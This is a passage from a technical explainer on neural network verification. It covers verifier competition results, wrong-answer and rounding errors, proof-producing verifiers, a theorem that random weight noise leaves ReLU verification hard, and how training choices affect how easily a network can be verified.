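Counterexamples are easier to find than proofs. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient and then tries to prove the rule with bounds, without splitting. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples, but only 54 of the 139 proofs. For the safety certificates it found all six counterexamples and none of the six proofs. One would expect this pattern for a co-NP-complete problem.

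Competition teams can adapt their tools to the benchmarks, but König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each. Of the 5,000 instances with ReLU networks, 4,672 were solved by at least one of the three verifiers that use graphics processors, but only 1,996 were solved by all three. So a user whose verifier runs out of time may still get an answer from a different one.

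Monotonicity rules have only recently become easy to submit to general verifiers. The competition's file format couldn't describe a property that applies the same network to two inputs until a new version was released in 2026. That year's competition also had a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity instances for ACAS Xu networks, and α,β-CROWN scored highest on it. Earlier benchmarks contained monotonicity properties in other forms. One covers networks that predict, for example, how many records a database query will return, and some of its properties require a larger output for a larger input. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances in this benchmark, while PyRAT, another complete verifier, solved 40.

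### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that a rule holds, the user normally has to trust the program, which may have bugs. A 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 false rules with hard-to-find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the benchmark, found a counterexample to every rule. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the rules as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18.

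Rounding causes a different kind of error, because an output close to the rule's bound can break the rule on one machine and obey it on another. On the CIFAR-100 networks in 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs. The organisers scored 19 of them as wrong when they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, and none when they allowed no such tolerance. In 2026 they stopped using these near misses to overturn another tool's proof.

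A proof-producing verifier records its search so that a much simpler program can check it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues described one in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree of splits, and each final branch contains the weights for a contradiction of the kind that Farkas' lemma guarantees. For the five-node network, the tree has one split and two branches:

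- If $x_1\ge x_2$, a counterexample needs $1+2x_2<1$, which contradicts $x_2\ge 0$.
- If $x_1\le x_2$, it needs $1+x_1+x_2<1$, which contradicts the sum of $x_1\ge 0$ and $x_2\ge 0$.

The proof must also justify the bounds that settled the other four nodes. Checking each step takes little time, but there may be exponentially many branches. Ladner and colleagues list proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition.

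### Does random noise remove the hard cases?

Hard networks might be unusual constructions that stop being hard if their weights change slightly. The simplex method is a precedent. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that a version of it takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the numbers in the problem.

Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that noise doesn't help ReLU verification in the same way. An adversary chooses a network. Each weight and bias $q$ then becomes $q+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is an independent standard normal draw, and the result is rounded to a fine grid and cut off at −2 and 2. The noise doesn't change the input region or the bound in the rule.

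The theorem relies on the standard assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. If so, no verifier that always answers correctly has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits and $1/\sigma$ for every network the adversary might choose. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, on the unit cube, with $\sigma=2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005.

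Wurm's 3-SAT network isn't suitable for this proof. The gap between its two possible largest outputs, 0 and 1, stays the same as the formula grows, while the combined effect of noise in thousands of weights can exceed it. Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas of two types: either some assignment satisfies every clause, or every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Håstad proved in 2001 that telling these two types apart is NP-hard. For a formula with $m$ clauses, Soltanalian builds a network whose largest output on the unit cube is

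$$\frac{m-u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

With 1,000 clauses, the largest output is about 333 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 300 if it isn't. The rule "the output is at most 316⅔" therefore has a margin of nearly 17 in both cases. On average, the noise shifts the output by at most about 9 anywhere on the cube. The margin and the bound on the noise both grow in proportion to $m$, so the margin is still larger than the bound for longer formulas. The probability that noise changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is below $10^{-54}$ here. Anyone with a fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore add the noise, run the verifier and find out whether the formula is satisfiable.

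Wurm summarises the result as "worst-case hardness survives generic noise". But the adversary still chooses the original network, and Soltanalian stresses that the theorem doesn't predict running times for trained networks. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast algorithms when there are few inputs or few undecided nodes, or when training produces large margins.

### Structure in trained networks

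The case for optimism is that trained networks have structure that verifiers can exploit, and training can create more of it. Some evidence comes from the six image classifiers behind the 60 selected cases, which Kaulen trained with a method that rewards tight bounds on the outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, two networks were trained and checked for pixel changes of up to 2/255, and two others for up to 8/255.

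| Largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Timeouts in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 658 |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 1,433 |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 134 |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 132 |

The verifier timed out far less often on the last two networks, even though the region it had to check was four times as wide in each coordinate. This is partly because these networks misclassify more of the original images, and those cases need no search. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate still falls from about 8% to 2% for the standard network and from 17% to 2% for the wide one. But the networks that are easier to check are also much less accurate.

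The competition also includes networks built from 3-SAT formulas, and in 2025 three tools solved all 100 of them. This is weak evidence against hardness in practice, because the formulas are random and have at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern SAT solver. Even at this size, another tool, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 true rules.

The helpful structure can also disappear without any change in what the network computes. A program called ReluSplitter takes a network and replaces settled nodes with undecided ones that have the same combined effect. For example, $h_1$ in the five-node network is always active on the unit square, where it equals $x_1+x_2+1$. One can write this as

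$$h_1=2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2),$$

and both of the new nodes are undecided. On a benchmark that contains original networks and altered versions of them, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances in 2025, and no other tool solved more than 35%. A developer who wants a network to be checkable can therefore train it to have many settled nodes, while a supplier who wants to hide a broken rule can do the opposite.
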